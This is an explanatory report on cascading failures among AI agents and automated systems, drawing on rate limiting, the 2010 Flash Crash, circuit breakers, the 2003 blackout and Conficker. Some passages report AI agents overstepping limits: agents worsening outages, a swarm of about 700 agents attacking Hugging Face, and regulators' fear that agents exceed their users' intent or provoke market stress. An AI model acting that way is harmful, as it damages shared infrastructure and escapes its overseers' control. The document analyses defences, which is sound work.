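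The first steps of the story are the most believable. Microsoft's systems did much the same in November 2026, when they moved traffic from one overloaded region to the next. Defences can also make an overload worse, as in July 2024, when an attack flooded Microsoft's cloud with traffic. Windows Central's *Yesterday's Azure and 365 server outage was caused by a DDoS attack* quotes the company's admission that an error in its defences "amplified the impact of the attack". The blackout is harder to believe, because when computing moves from one building to another, much of its electricity use moves with it. The essay says that experts could quibble with the details.

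Agents could also get in the way of the repair. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects companies to let agents respond to outages before any person does. He predicts that one day the agents will make a complicated failure worse, and that engineers will have to counter the agents' actions while trying to understand what happened. This is only a forecast, but the precaution would take little effort. Engineers should be able to suspend every agent's permission to change the system before they start a repair.

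Microsoft plans to use AI agents to help engineers analyse data about the health of its systems, according to IBTimes UK. Agents that only read data carry much less of this risk than agents that can restart servers or redirect traffic.

### What a rate limit allows

A common way to set a rate limit is the token bucket. Each account has an imaginary bucket that holds up to b tokens and gains r new ones every second. Each request uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the service refuses the request or makes it wait. The service therefore processes at most b + rt requests from an account in t seconds.

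With b = 100 and r = 10, the limit works out as follows:

| Time | Most requests from one account | Most requests from 700 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 110 | 77,000 |
| 1 minute | 700 | 490,000 |
| 1 hour | 36,100 | about 25.3 million |

The bucket size b limits the size of a sudden burst, and the refill rate r limits the long-run average rate. This works well when a few senders make most of the requests. If the FAA's flood came entirely from the two blocked sites, a limit of 10 requests a second for each would have cut it from at least 200 a second to about 20 after the initial burst.

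### Why limits on single accounts fail against many agents

The last column of the table shows that a limit on each account still lets hundreds of accounts together send a very large number of requests. If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had used its own account, they could have sent 490,000 requests in the first minute without any account breaking the rule.

A single account with this token bucket could have made all 7,677 actions of the attack's busiest day in under 13 minutes. No reasonable limit on volume would have caught the attack, because the damage came from what the agents did rather than from how many actions they took.

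When the problem is volume, a platform can instead limit the total number of requests it accepts. Suppose it accepts 20,000 requests a minute for one supplier, while 700 agents together send 490,000 and 10,000 ordinary customers send one each. If the platform picks requests at random, it accepts 4 percent of them and rejects those of about 9,600 customers.

Dividing the capacity fairly between accounts works much better. Every ordinary customer gets one request through, which leaves 10,000 for the agents, or about 14 each. But this protects the customers only while they greatly outnumber the agents' accounts. If an agent can open a thousand new accounts, it gets a share for each one.

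A stronger rule would set one limit for all the accounts that belong to the same organization. It would work only as well as the platform could identify who owns each account. It would also do little against the hinge cascade, in which a dozen independent companies each sent only a few orders.

### Should a limit queue requests or drop them?

Suppose a cascade has 1,000 live actions, a branching number of 1.5 and a new generation every minute. All the actions pass through a platform that allows 1,000 a minute. Each minute, those 1,000 actions trigger 1,500 more, which is 500 over the limit.

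If the platform queues the extra 500, it slows the cascade without changing the branching number. After an hour, 30,000 actions are waiting. Even if every company then fixed its software so that no action triggered another, the queue would take half an hour to empty at the permitted rate. If the platform lifts the limit before the companies fix their software, all 30,000 actions run at once.

Dropping the extra 500 prevents the queue but doesn't end the cascade, because the platform still lets 1,000 actions through every minute, and they trigger another 1,500. To end the cascade, the platform can either push the branching number below 1 by dropping more than a third of all triggers, even when the total is small, or refuse everything for one full generation.

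| What the platform does | State after one hour | What happens when it lifts the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Queues everything above 1,000 a minute | 1,000 actions a minute, 30,000 waiting | The waiting actions run and the cascade grows again |
| Drops everything above 1,000 a minute | 1,000 actions a minute, none waiting | The cascade grows again by half each minute |
| Drops half of all triggers at random | Over, probably within half an hour or so | Nothing is left to grow |
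| Refuses everything for one minute | Over after that minute | Nothing is left to grow, unless senders retry |

Dropping excess requests can still produce a queue if the senders retry. The web's standard refusal for excess traffic, error 429 ("too many requests"), may include a time to try again. A well-behaved program keeps its request and resends it at that time, so the request waits on the sender's machine instead of the platform's. To end a cascade, the platform has to tell programs not to retry when it refuses their requests, and the programs have to comply.

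Dropping also has a drawback, because ordinary requests are lost along with the cascade's. Queueing is clearly better for e-mail. During the November outage, Exchange Online retried messages for 48 hours instead of 24, and Microsoft says it eventually delivered every queued business message. Dropping may be better for automated purchase orders, since a company that still needs the hinges can order them again the next morning.

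### What platforms have done about agent traffic

Model providers have mainly tried to control the cost of agents. In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits to its subscriptions, after some customers kept its coding agent running around the clock. In April 2026 it stopped letting subscribers use their plans for outside agent programs such as OpenClaw and began charging separately for that use. These rules could slow a runaway agent once it used up its allowance. But they count each customer's use separately, so a cascade could spread across many customers without any of them reaching a limit.

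GitHub had a similar problem with Copilot, its coding assistant. In April 2026 it paused new sign-ups for paid individual plans and tightened usage limits, because long agent sessions running in parallel needed far more computing power than the plans were designed for.

GitHub's limits are more relevant to cascades. A signed-in user's programs can generally make 5,000 requests an hour, but only about 80 a minute and 500 an hour can create content such as issues and comments. The stricter limit is useful because new issues and comments can start other people's workflows. But it applies to each account separately, so 700 accounts could create 350,000 items in an hour. In May 2025 GitHub also tightened its limits for visitors who are not signed in.

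GitHub also has a rule to prevent loops. When a workflow acts with the temporary credential that GitHub gives it, most of its actions cannot start further workflows. This brings the branching number for those actions close to zero without counting requests. But developers who want one workflow to start another can get around the rule by using a different credential.

Amazon's cloud has something close to the hop count that mail servers use. Lambda, its service for running small programs when an event occurs, can detect when a program has triggered itself again through certain other Amazon services. Since 2023 it has stopped such a chain by default after about 16 rounds. Each event carries the count with it, so the limit works across any number of accounts and however slowly the loop runs. The count is lost when the chain leaves the Amazon services that support it, for example when a program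 sends its result to another company's agent and that agent sends back a new request.

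## The 2010 Flash Crash and market circuit breakers

Exchanges can stop trading among thousands of firms at once, a power that no platform in the earlier cases had. A market circuit breaker is a rule that halts or restricts trading when prices move past a set threshold. US exchanges introduced the first ones in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6 percent in a day. Most of the current rules date from the years after May 6, 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

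### May 6, 2010

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One contract was worth a little over $50,000, and all E-mini trading took place at CME, a Chicago exchange. Two regulators investigated the crash: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures. According to their *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main indices were already down more than 4 percent that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6 percent within minutes.

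At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. It wanted to protect shares it owned against a further fall. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The company had once taken more than five hours to complete a sale of this size, but this one took about 20 minutes.

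Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They soon began reselling the contracts, often to each other. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. The selling program set its pace by trading volume alone, so this burst of trading made it sell faster.

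A simplified calculation shows how, under such a rule, the program's own sales can trigger more sales. If each contract the program sells changes hands m times in the next minute, the program then sells another 0.09 × m contracts. When m exceeds about 11, each sale leads to more than one further sale, so the branching number is above 1. Nobody has published m for that afternoon, and much of the volume had nothing to do with the program. By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or 2,700 a minute.

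The fall spread from Chicago to New York because other firms bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. By 2:45:28, the waiting buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 E-minis, less than 1 percent of that morning's number. CME's executive chairman, Terrence Duffy (2010), told the Senate that just before then the price had dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1 percent, in about half a second. Several firms sold a total of 1,100 contracts in that half second.

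CME's computers then paused trading for five seconds. The pause is meant to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell automatically once the price falls to a certain level. One stop order's sale can push the price down to the next one's level. Before carrying out these orders, the computers check whether a chain of them would move the E-mini's price by more than 6 points, and if so, they pause trading. Firms can still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. An auction then sets a single price at which trading restarts.

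The E-mini stabilized when trading resumed at 2:45:33 and soon began to rise, but many individual shares had yet to reach their lows. The consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds took place at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices, and the exchanges later cancelled them. Some of these trades were at "stub quotes", absurd prices that trading firms had entered as placeholders and never expected anyone to accept.

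The crash did not trigger a market-wide trading halt. The rule at the time required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which fell only about 9 percent. A 10 percent fall would not have triggered one either, because the rule did not allow a halt at that level after 2:30 p.m.

### Who or what caused the crash?

In 2015 US authorities blamed the crash partly on Navinder Sarao, a London trader. They accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. He pleaded guilty the next year and agreed to pay more than $38 million. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), the court found that his program ran for more than 4 hours and 25 minutes on May 6, 2010, and changed its orders over 81,000 times. Its orders made up 20 to 29 percent of the sell side of the E-mini market,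 but only 81 of its contracts traded.

According to the court order, Sarao contributed to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders, and that imbalance contributed to the crash along with other events. This is a weaker claim than that he caused the crash. His program's orders were also gone by 2:40 p.m., before the steepest part of the fall, and because he settled, he had reasons to accept the regulator's wording.

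Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined every E-mini order to the millisecond in their draft study, *The Flash Crash*. They found that sell orders as far from the current price as Sarao's had little or no effect on later prices, and they consider it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash. They think Waddell & Reed's sale in an already unsettled market is enough to explain it. They concede that some trading programs may have reacted to Sarao's orders, because nobody outside the firms knows what signals those programs responded to.

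High-frequency traders have also been blamed for the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, used CME's records of each account's trades that day and on the three days before. As prices fell, the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern as on the earlier days. The combined net position of all the firms that bought and resold within the day, including the slower ones, never exceeded 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000 even if they had behaved perfectly. This supports the regulators' account but is not independent of it, because all four researchers had worked for the CFTC and the official report drew on an early version of their paper.

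It is less certain that the pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, reached the market later and later as the crash went on. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to mark these trades as delayed, and the recovery began immediately after. Traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. The researchers call this explanation preliminary and accept that the pause may also have been necessary.

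The pause applied to everyone trading the E-mini, so CME could stop the fall without knowing what had caused it or whose program was responsible.

### Four kinds of brake

US share trading now has four main brakes, and they differ in how much of the market they stop.

| Brake | What sets it off | What it does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7 or 13 percent below the previous day's close, before 3:25 p.m. | Stops all share trading for 15 minutes, at most once a day for each level | Nobody on the day. The exchanges' common rules apply automatically |
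| | The S&P 500 falls 20 percent at any time of the trading day | Closes the market until the next day | The same |
| Price bands for single shares | A share reaches the edge of a band around its average price in the last five minutes | Blocks trades outside the band and, if the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, pauses the share for five minutes | The share's main exchange, under automatic rules |
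| Cancellation of erroneous trades | A trade took place far from the market price | Undoes the trade afterwards | Exchange officials, usually after a request within 30 minutes |
| Broker's controls | A client's order breaks a credit limit or looks like a mistake | Blocks the order before it reaches an exchange | Each broker, through limits it sets in advance |

The bands are usually 5 percent in each direction for large companies' shares and 10 percent for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares. They let trading continue at reasonable prices, so a brief mistake need not halt it.

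The exchanges have had trouble finding the right market-wide thresholds. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges, the brokers' regulator FINRA and advisers from trading firms, describes their history. The first rule halted trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was 12 percent in 1988. As the index rose, a fixed number of points became a smaller percentage. On October 27, 1997, the limit was 350 points, and a fall of only 4.54 percent stopped the market. Share prices had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945.

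The exchanges then switched to percentage thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent. After the Flash Crash they decided that 10 percent was too high and settled on declines of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500. The SEC gave the same three levels in a 2021 release.

### Blocking one client's orders

The broker's control is the closest of the four to an off switch for a single agent. In November 2010 the SEC adopted the Market Access Rule, which applies to brokers that send clients' orders to an exchange or let clients send them directly. The broker must automatically check each order before it goes out and block it if it exceeds the client's credit limit or appears to be an error. The broker must control these checks itself. Before the rule, some brokers let clients send orders through the broker's access to an exchange without any such check.

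A failure at the broker Knight Capital in 2012 showed that the rule was needed but was not enough on its own. In late July, Knight put new software on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, defective function, which new orders switched on when the software went into use on August 1. In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 companies' shares. Knight lost over $460 million.

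Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new software, which they thought was to blame, from the seven servers that were working properly. This switched on the old function there as well. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule, partly because Knight had no adequate check that the orders it sent matched those it had received. The market-wide halt did not trigger because the S&P 500 barely moved.

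A working broker control would have stopped Knight's orders without affecting anyone else's. Such controls can do little when prices fall because many clients at many brokers each sell a modest amount, so stopping that kind of fall requires halting trading for everyone.

### The halts of March 2020

Fear of COVID-19 set off four market-wide halts in ten days, the first since 1997. Each was at the 7 percent level.

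| Date | Halt began (Eastern time) | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | -8.01% | -7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | -9.58% | -9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | -12.18% | -12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | -9.83% | -5.2% |

Once a second, a central data system compares the S&P 500 with the thresholds for halting trading. When the index crosses one, the system sends a message to everyone who receives its data. The main exchange for each share then sends a halt message for that share, and the options exchanges stop trading too. In March 2020 this process halted trading in more than 9,000 shares and funds and about 900,000 series of options.

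The exchanges used people as well as computers to coordinate halts. Each time a halt looked likely, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators, and kept it open until trading resumed. CME did not receive the automatic message, so its staff listened to the call and stopped futures trading by hand. This took about a minute, during which traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts. The options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts began.

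The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed, and every share in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The group compared the four days with January 2020 and other volatile days that spring, but none of these shows what would have happened on March 9 without a halt, and violent price swings often fade by themselves. The exchanges and trading firms were also judging a rule they had helped design.

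*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a stricter method, difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time in an affected group and a comparison group. It found that prices swung more just after trading resumed, and that the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened. Trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. So the first minutes after a halt may be rough even if the halt achieves its purpose of bringing buyers back.

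Trading pauses in individual stocks were far more common. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that more than 28 percent of the stocks on the two main US exchanges were paused at least once in March 2020, compared with 1.4 percent in January.

### When single pauses get in each other's way

On August 24, 2015, after share prices fell steeply in China, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds 1,278 times. The pauses affected only 471 shares and funds, an average of nearly three pauses each. Most of the 471 were exchange-traded funds, which own a basket of shares and trade like a single share.

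A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many shares had opened late or paused, so traders could not tell what a basket was worth or sell its contents, and many stopped buying the funds. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell as much as 26 percent, while the index was never down much more than 5 percent. Falling funds then hit their own bands and paused, which made them harder for others to use.

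In this case the trading pauses helped spread the disruption. Each pause made sense for the share it protected, but it also removed information and trading partners that other programs depended on. The index did not fall far enough to trigger a market-wide halt, which would at least have stopped all trading at once. The index was also slow to reflect the fall because it used old prices for shares that had not opened yet.

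### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

A trader who expects a halt may sell early, while selling is still possible. If many traders do this, their selling pushes the price toward the threshold that triggers the halt, which economists call the magnet effect.

In China, a rule that took effect on January 4, 2016 halted stock trading for 15 minutes when an index of 300 large companies fell 5 percent, and closed the market for the day when it fell 7 percent. The index reached both levels on the first day. On January 7, trading halted at 9:42 a.m., resumed at 9:57, and ended for the day about two minutes later, after less than 15 minutes of trading in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said that it had made matters worse.

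China's experience is an imperfect test of circuit breakers because its currency was weakening and investors were worried that a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to end. The design was also poor. Falls of 5 percent had been fairly frequent in the previous year, and after the first halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would close the market for the day.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) explains the effect with a mathematical model. In the model, investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't reduce their risk during a halt, so they sell as the price nears the threshold. Their selling lowers the price, makes it swing more and raises the chance of a halt. The model shows that the effect can arise among investors who behave sensibly, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is in a real market.

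The evidence from March 2020 is mixed on whether traders rush to trade before a halt. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE), the exchanges' trade body, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that price falls seemed to speed up towards the threshold.

The MWCB Working Group rejects the magnet effect for the 7 and 13 percent levels. It points out that the index fell 6.07 percent on March 11 before rising again, and that on March 16 the index came within a percentage point of the second threshold without reaching it. These are useful counterexamples, but three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight. Traders had hours to watch the index fall toward the threshold only on March 18, so there is effectively one case to study.

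Single-share pauses provide many more cases to study. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, examined them on the Nasdaq exchange. They found that pauses helped traders work out a share's proper price and tended to break a trend, but that prices swung more afterwards and trading became more expensive. The rule's existence also changed how traders behaved before a pause.

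The distance between thresholds probably matters a lot. In 1997, the Dow was down about 4.5 percent when the first halt ended. It reached the next limit, at about 7 percent, 24 minutes later, and the market closed. China's thresholds were similarly close together. The US gap is now 6 percentage points, and none of the four halts under it led to a second one on the same day.

### October 2025: liquidation without a common halt

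Cryptocurrency exchanges have no market-wide halt. On October 10, 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. Over the next 24 hours, exchanges forcibly closed about $19 billion of customers' positions, according to the data company CoinGlass. The closures affected some 1.6 million accounts. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to below $105,000, and many smaller currencies briefly lost more than half their value.

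Most of the positions were in perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a currency and never expire. A customer who deposits $1,000 can hold, for example, a $10,000 position. If the price falls 10 percent, the deposit is gone. Shortly before that point, the exchange's liquidation engine takes over the position and sells it without needing a person's approval. The sale lowers the price, which may trigger the forced sale of the next customer's position.

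Suppose that selling $100 million of a currency lowers its price by 1 percent, and that each 1 percent fall forces the sale of another $75 million. The branching number is then 0.75, and an initial fall of 2 percent grows to a total of 2/(1 - 0.75), or 8 percent. If nervous traders withdraw half their buy orders, selling $100 million may lower the price by 2 percent instead. The branching number then rises to 1.5, and the price keeps falling until buyers return or there are no more positions bought with borrowed money left to sell.

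The exchanges dealt with this separately:

- Hyperliquid, which had about $10 billion of the liquidations, stayed open. When forced sales could no longer cover the losses, it used "auto-deleveraging", closing the positions of customers who were making a profit. This limits further selling on the exchange. But a customer may have held such a position to offset a loss elsewhere, and now has to sell something else.
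- Binance, the largest exchange, also kept trading. It valued some of its customers' collateral by the prices on its own site, where one currency meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents. The same currency stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Binance later paid affected customers about $283 million and changed how it calculated these prices.
- dYdX stopped for about eight hours, but only because of a software fault. When it restarted, some of its computers were still using old prices, and it carried out trades and liquidations at the wrong ones.

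CoinGlass warned that the true total was probably higher, because Binance published at most one liquidation a second. CME has circuit breakers for its bitcoin futures, but it had closed for the weekend before the worst of the fall.

If a single crypto exchange had halted trading, its customers could not have sold or added to their deposits while the price kept moving on other exchanges. When trading resumed, its liquidation engine might have had to close even more positions at once. The exchange would also have lost business to competitors that stayed open. Every exchange therefore had a reason to keep trading, even though all of them might have gained from pausing together.

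A common halt would also have needed a way to deal with the debts. Fifteen minutes would have given customers time to deposit more money, but would not have made the borrowed positions safer if the price had really changed.

### Could a halt work for AI agents?

Some researchers have proposed circuit breakers for economies of AI agents. A market halt depends on five conditions, and few of them hold for agents acting across the internet.

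The first condition is a shared venue. US shares trade on many exchanges, but they all use the same halt message, and CME can join by conference call. Agents reach other companies through email, code hosts, cloud providers and direct connections, and no single message stops all of these. If one cloud provider refused new customers, agents would try the next, much as traders spread the price fall from Chicago to New York in 2010.

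A halt also needs a single measure to trigger it. The S&P 500 works well because steep falls are rare and everyone agrees on the number. Cascades between agents have no such measure. In the hinge example every order looked normal, and the LiteLLM attack took only two uploads. A platform could count how often one automated account triggers another, but it would have to keep adjusting the threshold. If agent traffic doubled every year, a threshold fixed at five times today's normal traffic would halt ordinary work after about two years and four months.

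Exchanges also compare prices with the previous day's close, halt for a fixed time and announce when they will reopen. A platform could easily halt for 15 minutes too, but reopening would be harder. An exchange's auction matches waiting buy and sell orders with each other, which removes them from the queue. Most waiting requests from agents have nothing to match, so they would all run when the halt ended. A platform would need to let senders cancel their requests before it reopened, as CME does with orders, and give the agents' owners enough time to do so.

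Legal authority may be the biggest obstacle. Brokers and trading firms accept an exchange's rules when they join, and regulators can enforce those rules. Because a market-wide halt applies to every exchange, none loses customers by obeying it, whereas the supplier in the hinge example would lose sales if it stopped alone. A platform can suspend accounts under its terms of service, but it has no authority over two companies whose agents deal with each other directly, perhaps in different countries.

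Finally, the work has to be able to wait. Someone who owns 100 shares before a halt still owns 100 afterwards, although they may be worth less. An order for hinges can also wait, but a message about a hospital patient may not be able to. Some jobs are also dangerous to stop halfway, such as when an agent has cancelled one delivery but not yet booked the replacement.

A halt could still make sense on a single platform for one type of action. A package registry could pause new releases for an hour during an attack, because it controls the uploads and most releases can wait. Urgent security fixes would need an exception, as they do from waiting periods. The pause could keep attackers from using stolen credentials to publish more altered packages on the registry, though the credentials could still work elsewhere.

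### What regulators say about AI agents in trading

Financial regulators have mostly relied on existing rules. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading firms using similar AI models could take the same positions and then react in the same way in a crisis. It also raised the possibility that a model could learn that market stress creates chances for profit and act to make stress more likely. The committee did not claim that either had happened.

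In June 2025, the US SEC withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and advisers use predictive software with investors. The rule would not have created a trading halt. That December, FINRA warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents might act without a person's approval, go beyond what their users intended or make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms monitor agents, decide where a person must be involved and restrict what the agents can do.

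In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, called for better monitoring of how financial firms use AI and of their dependence on a few suppliers. In January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticized the Bank of England and the country's financial regulators for waiting too long. The committee asked for stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock involving AI.

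None of these documents proposes a new halt for AI agents. In October 2024, the International Monetary Fund suggested that regulators consider whether AI trading requires new circuit breakers or changes to existing ones, but it did not specify a threshold or say who would operate them.

Existing safeguards already apply to agents to some extent. A market-wide halt stops an agent's trades along with everyone else's, and a US broker must check an agent's orders in the same way as a person's. But these safeguards are weak against the problem the Bank of England described, in which agents built on the same model all sell the same shares. If thousands of customers use such agents, each may stay within its broker's limit, and no broker can see more than its own clients' orders.

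## Emergency contact schemes: internet operators, power grids and AI companies

When no exchange can halt everyone at once, the organizations in a chain have to contact each other. An emergency contact scheme lets them quickly find someone at another organization who is able to act. Power companies have phoned each other in emergencies for decades, and the blackout of August 14, 2003, shows how such calls can fail.

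### Telephone calls during the 2003 blackout

About 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost power that afternoon. A joint US-Canada task force reconstructed the events in its 2004 final report.

The trouble began around Cleveland, Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid. Its alarm software failed, and nobody in the control room noticed for more than an hour. Three large lines then switched off after sagging into trees that FirstEnergy had not cut back. When one line drops out, its power moves to others, which may then overload.

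| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails. |
| 2:32 | American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, telephones about a brief fault on a line the two companies share. FirstEnergy has seen no alarm. |
| 3:05 | The first large line fails. |
| 3:19 | AEP calls again to confirm the earlier fault. FirstEnergy's operator still sees no problem. |
| 3:32 | The second large line fails. |
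| 3:36 | MISO, the coordinator for FirstEnergy's region, calls about a possible overload. |
| 3:41 | The third large line, the one shared with AEP, fails. |
| About 3:45 | A nuclear plant warns FirstEnergy that it may not stay connected much longer. |
| 4:05:57 | A fourth large line fails from overload, and the cascade becomes uncontrollable. |
| 4:13 | The cascade is essentially over. |

Each caller knew only part of what was happening. AEP knew about the shared line, but AEP was in a different coordinator's area, PJM's. MISO had a program that estimated the state of the whole regional grid, but for most of the afternoon it gave no usable results, partly because an analyst had forgotten to turn its automatic updates back on. The two coordinators had no joint procedure for handling a danger that one saw in the other's area.

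The only option left was load shedding, which here meant cutting off some customers. The task force concluded that by about 3:46, when the companies had begun to understand the danger, only cutting at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have averted the blackout, and that even this might have come too late. The blackout eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts, about 41 times as much. FirstEnergy could have disconnected customers itself but didn't know how serious the situation was. The task force found that MISO also lacked a clear view of the situation, and that it lacked clear authority.

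### Orders that utilities must obey

In 2003 the power industry's reliability rules were voluntary. Congress changed this in 2005, and NERC, the industry's standards body, has enforced mandatory rules under federal supervision since June 2007. Fines could initially reach $1 million per violation per day.

Every part of the grid now has a reliability coordinator who can order a utility to disconnect customers. The utility must comply unless doing so is physically impossible, would endanger people or equipment, or would break the law. Anyone who receives such an order by telephone in an emergency must repeat it back so the caller can correct any misunderstanding. The task force also recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut customers off under approved rules. Without that protection, an operator who prevents a blackout may have to answer to thousands of angry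 customers with no proof that a blackout was coming.

Texas needed these powers in February 2021, when a winter storm disabled power plants across the state. Its grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to disconnect customers, cutting demand by up to 20,000 megawatts at the peak. The grid's frequency fell below a level at which more power plants would have started to disconnect after nine minutes, and it stayed below that level for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. The orders probably saved the grid from total collapse, but more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days in freezing weather.

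A coordinator can use its authority effectively only if it can see the problem. In September 2011, four years after the rules became mandatory, a cascade in Arizona and Southern California cut power to about 2.7 million customers within 11 minutes. Federal investigators found that operators still knew too little about what was happening on their neighbours' grids.

For faster events, utilities use relays that automatically disconnect customers. North American grids normally run at 60 hertz, and the frequency drops when demand exceeds supply. In the northeastern United States, larger utilities set their relays to cut about 7 percent of demand at 59.5 hertz and about 7 percent more at each of three lower levels, each time within 0.3 seconds. Each relay measures the local frequency, so it can act without a telephone call or information about the cause.

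Such relays already existed in 2003, and some of them disconnected customers during the blackout. They could not stop it at the start because they respond to frequency, which stayed near normal until the last few minutes. The early warning sign around Cleveland was low voltage, and FirstEnergy had no relays there that disconnected customers when voltage fell.

### Addresses and telephones for the internet's operators

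The internet has no coordinator who can give binding orders, so its operators first tried to make themselves easy to find. RFC 2142, a standard from 1997, reserves e-mail addresses at every organization's domain, such as "abuse" for complaints about misuse, "noc" (network operations center) for network problems and "security" for security questions. A sender therefore needs to know only the organization's domain name. The standard requires delivery to a suitable recipient but sets no deadline for an answer.

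RFC 9116, published in 2022, defines security.txt, a text file that an organization puts at a fixed location on its website. The file must give a contact and an expiry date, preferably less than a year away, so readers can tell whether the information is current. It is mainly for people reporting security weaknesses, so the contact may be a web form that somebody checks only on weekdays. Attackers who take over the website can also change the file.

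INOC-DBA is closer to an emergency line. Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that supports internet infrastructure, announced this private telephone system for network operators in 2002. Routers identify each large network by a number, and operators dial that number to reach the network's control room. Outsiders can't dial in, so the person answering has some assurance about who is calling.

The numbering solves much of the attribution problem because each network's number also appears in the messages networks exchange about where to send traffic. On February 24, 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. Its carrier, PCCW of Hong Kong, passed the route on. Routers around the world automatically followed it and sent YouTube's visitors to Pakistan, so the failure cascaded across organizations without any AI.

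The false route contained Pakistan Telecom's network number, so anyone examining it could identify the company. YouTube began announcing competing routes 80 minutes after the start and recovered part of its traffic. PCCW ended the problem after 2 hours and 14 minutes by refusing Pakistan Telecom's routes. The most useful person to call was therefore at PCCW, which had neither started the problem nor suffered much from it. An AI agent's order or message usually contains no such identifying number, so its recipient may not know which company to call, let alone which intermediary could cut the connection.

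### Conficker and 50,000 domain names a day

The largest emergency effort of this kind began in early 2009 against Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine). It had infected several million Windows computers since November 2008. Every day, each infected machine used the date to generate a list of domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's creators needed to register only one of the names to reach any machine that tried it.

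Researchers analyzed the worm and found they could calculate the same names in advance. The first versions produced 250 names a day under a few endings, such as .com and .org. In February 2009, Microsoft, security companies, researchers, domain registries and ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, announced a joint effort that became known as the Conficker Working Group. The registries blocked the names or let the group register them first. The group directed many of the names to its own servers, called sinkholes, which recorded the machines that contacted them.

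The worm's creators responded in March with a version that would generate 50,000 domain names a day from April 1, spread over about 110 national and other endings. Each infected machine would try 500 of them. The group had less than four weeks to reach registries around the world, many of which had no ICANN contract obliging them to help. Some of the names already belonged to real owners, including one of Southwest Airlines' domains, so nobody could just block the whole list.

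The group needed nearly every registry to cooperate. If the names were spread evenly and one registry refused to help, about 455 names a day would stay open under its ending. If the attackers registered them all, a machine trying 500 names at random would have about a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Even if each of the 110 registries had a 99 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance of all of them agreeing would be only 33 percent.

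In practice, the registries cooperated to a remarkable degree. According to a review of the effort for the US Department of Homeland Security, members considered their greatest success to be keeping the malware's creators from controlling the infected machines, and their greatest failure to be not cleaning those machines. The blocking was only partly successful, because the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In April the creators used this route to install a spam program and fake antivirus software.

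The group could not use its sinkholes to switch the worm off. Conficker accepted only instructions that carried its creators' digital signature, and changing strangers' computers without permission could have been illegal. Millions of owners were left to clean their own machines, and many did not know they were infected. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten counted nearly a million infected machines six years after the group set up its sinkholes, although the worm's creators had abandoned them long ago. National clean-up centers had made no visible difference.

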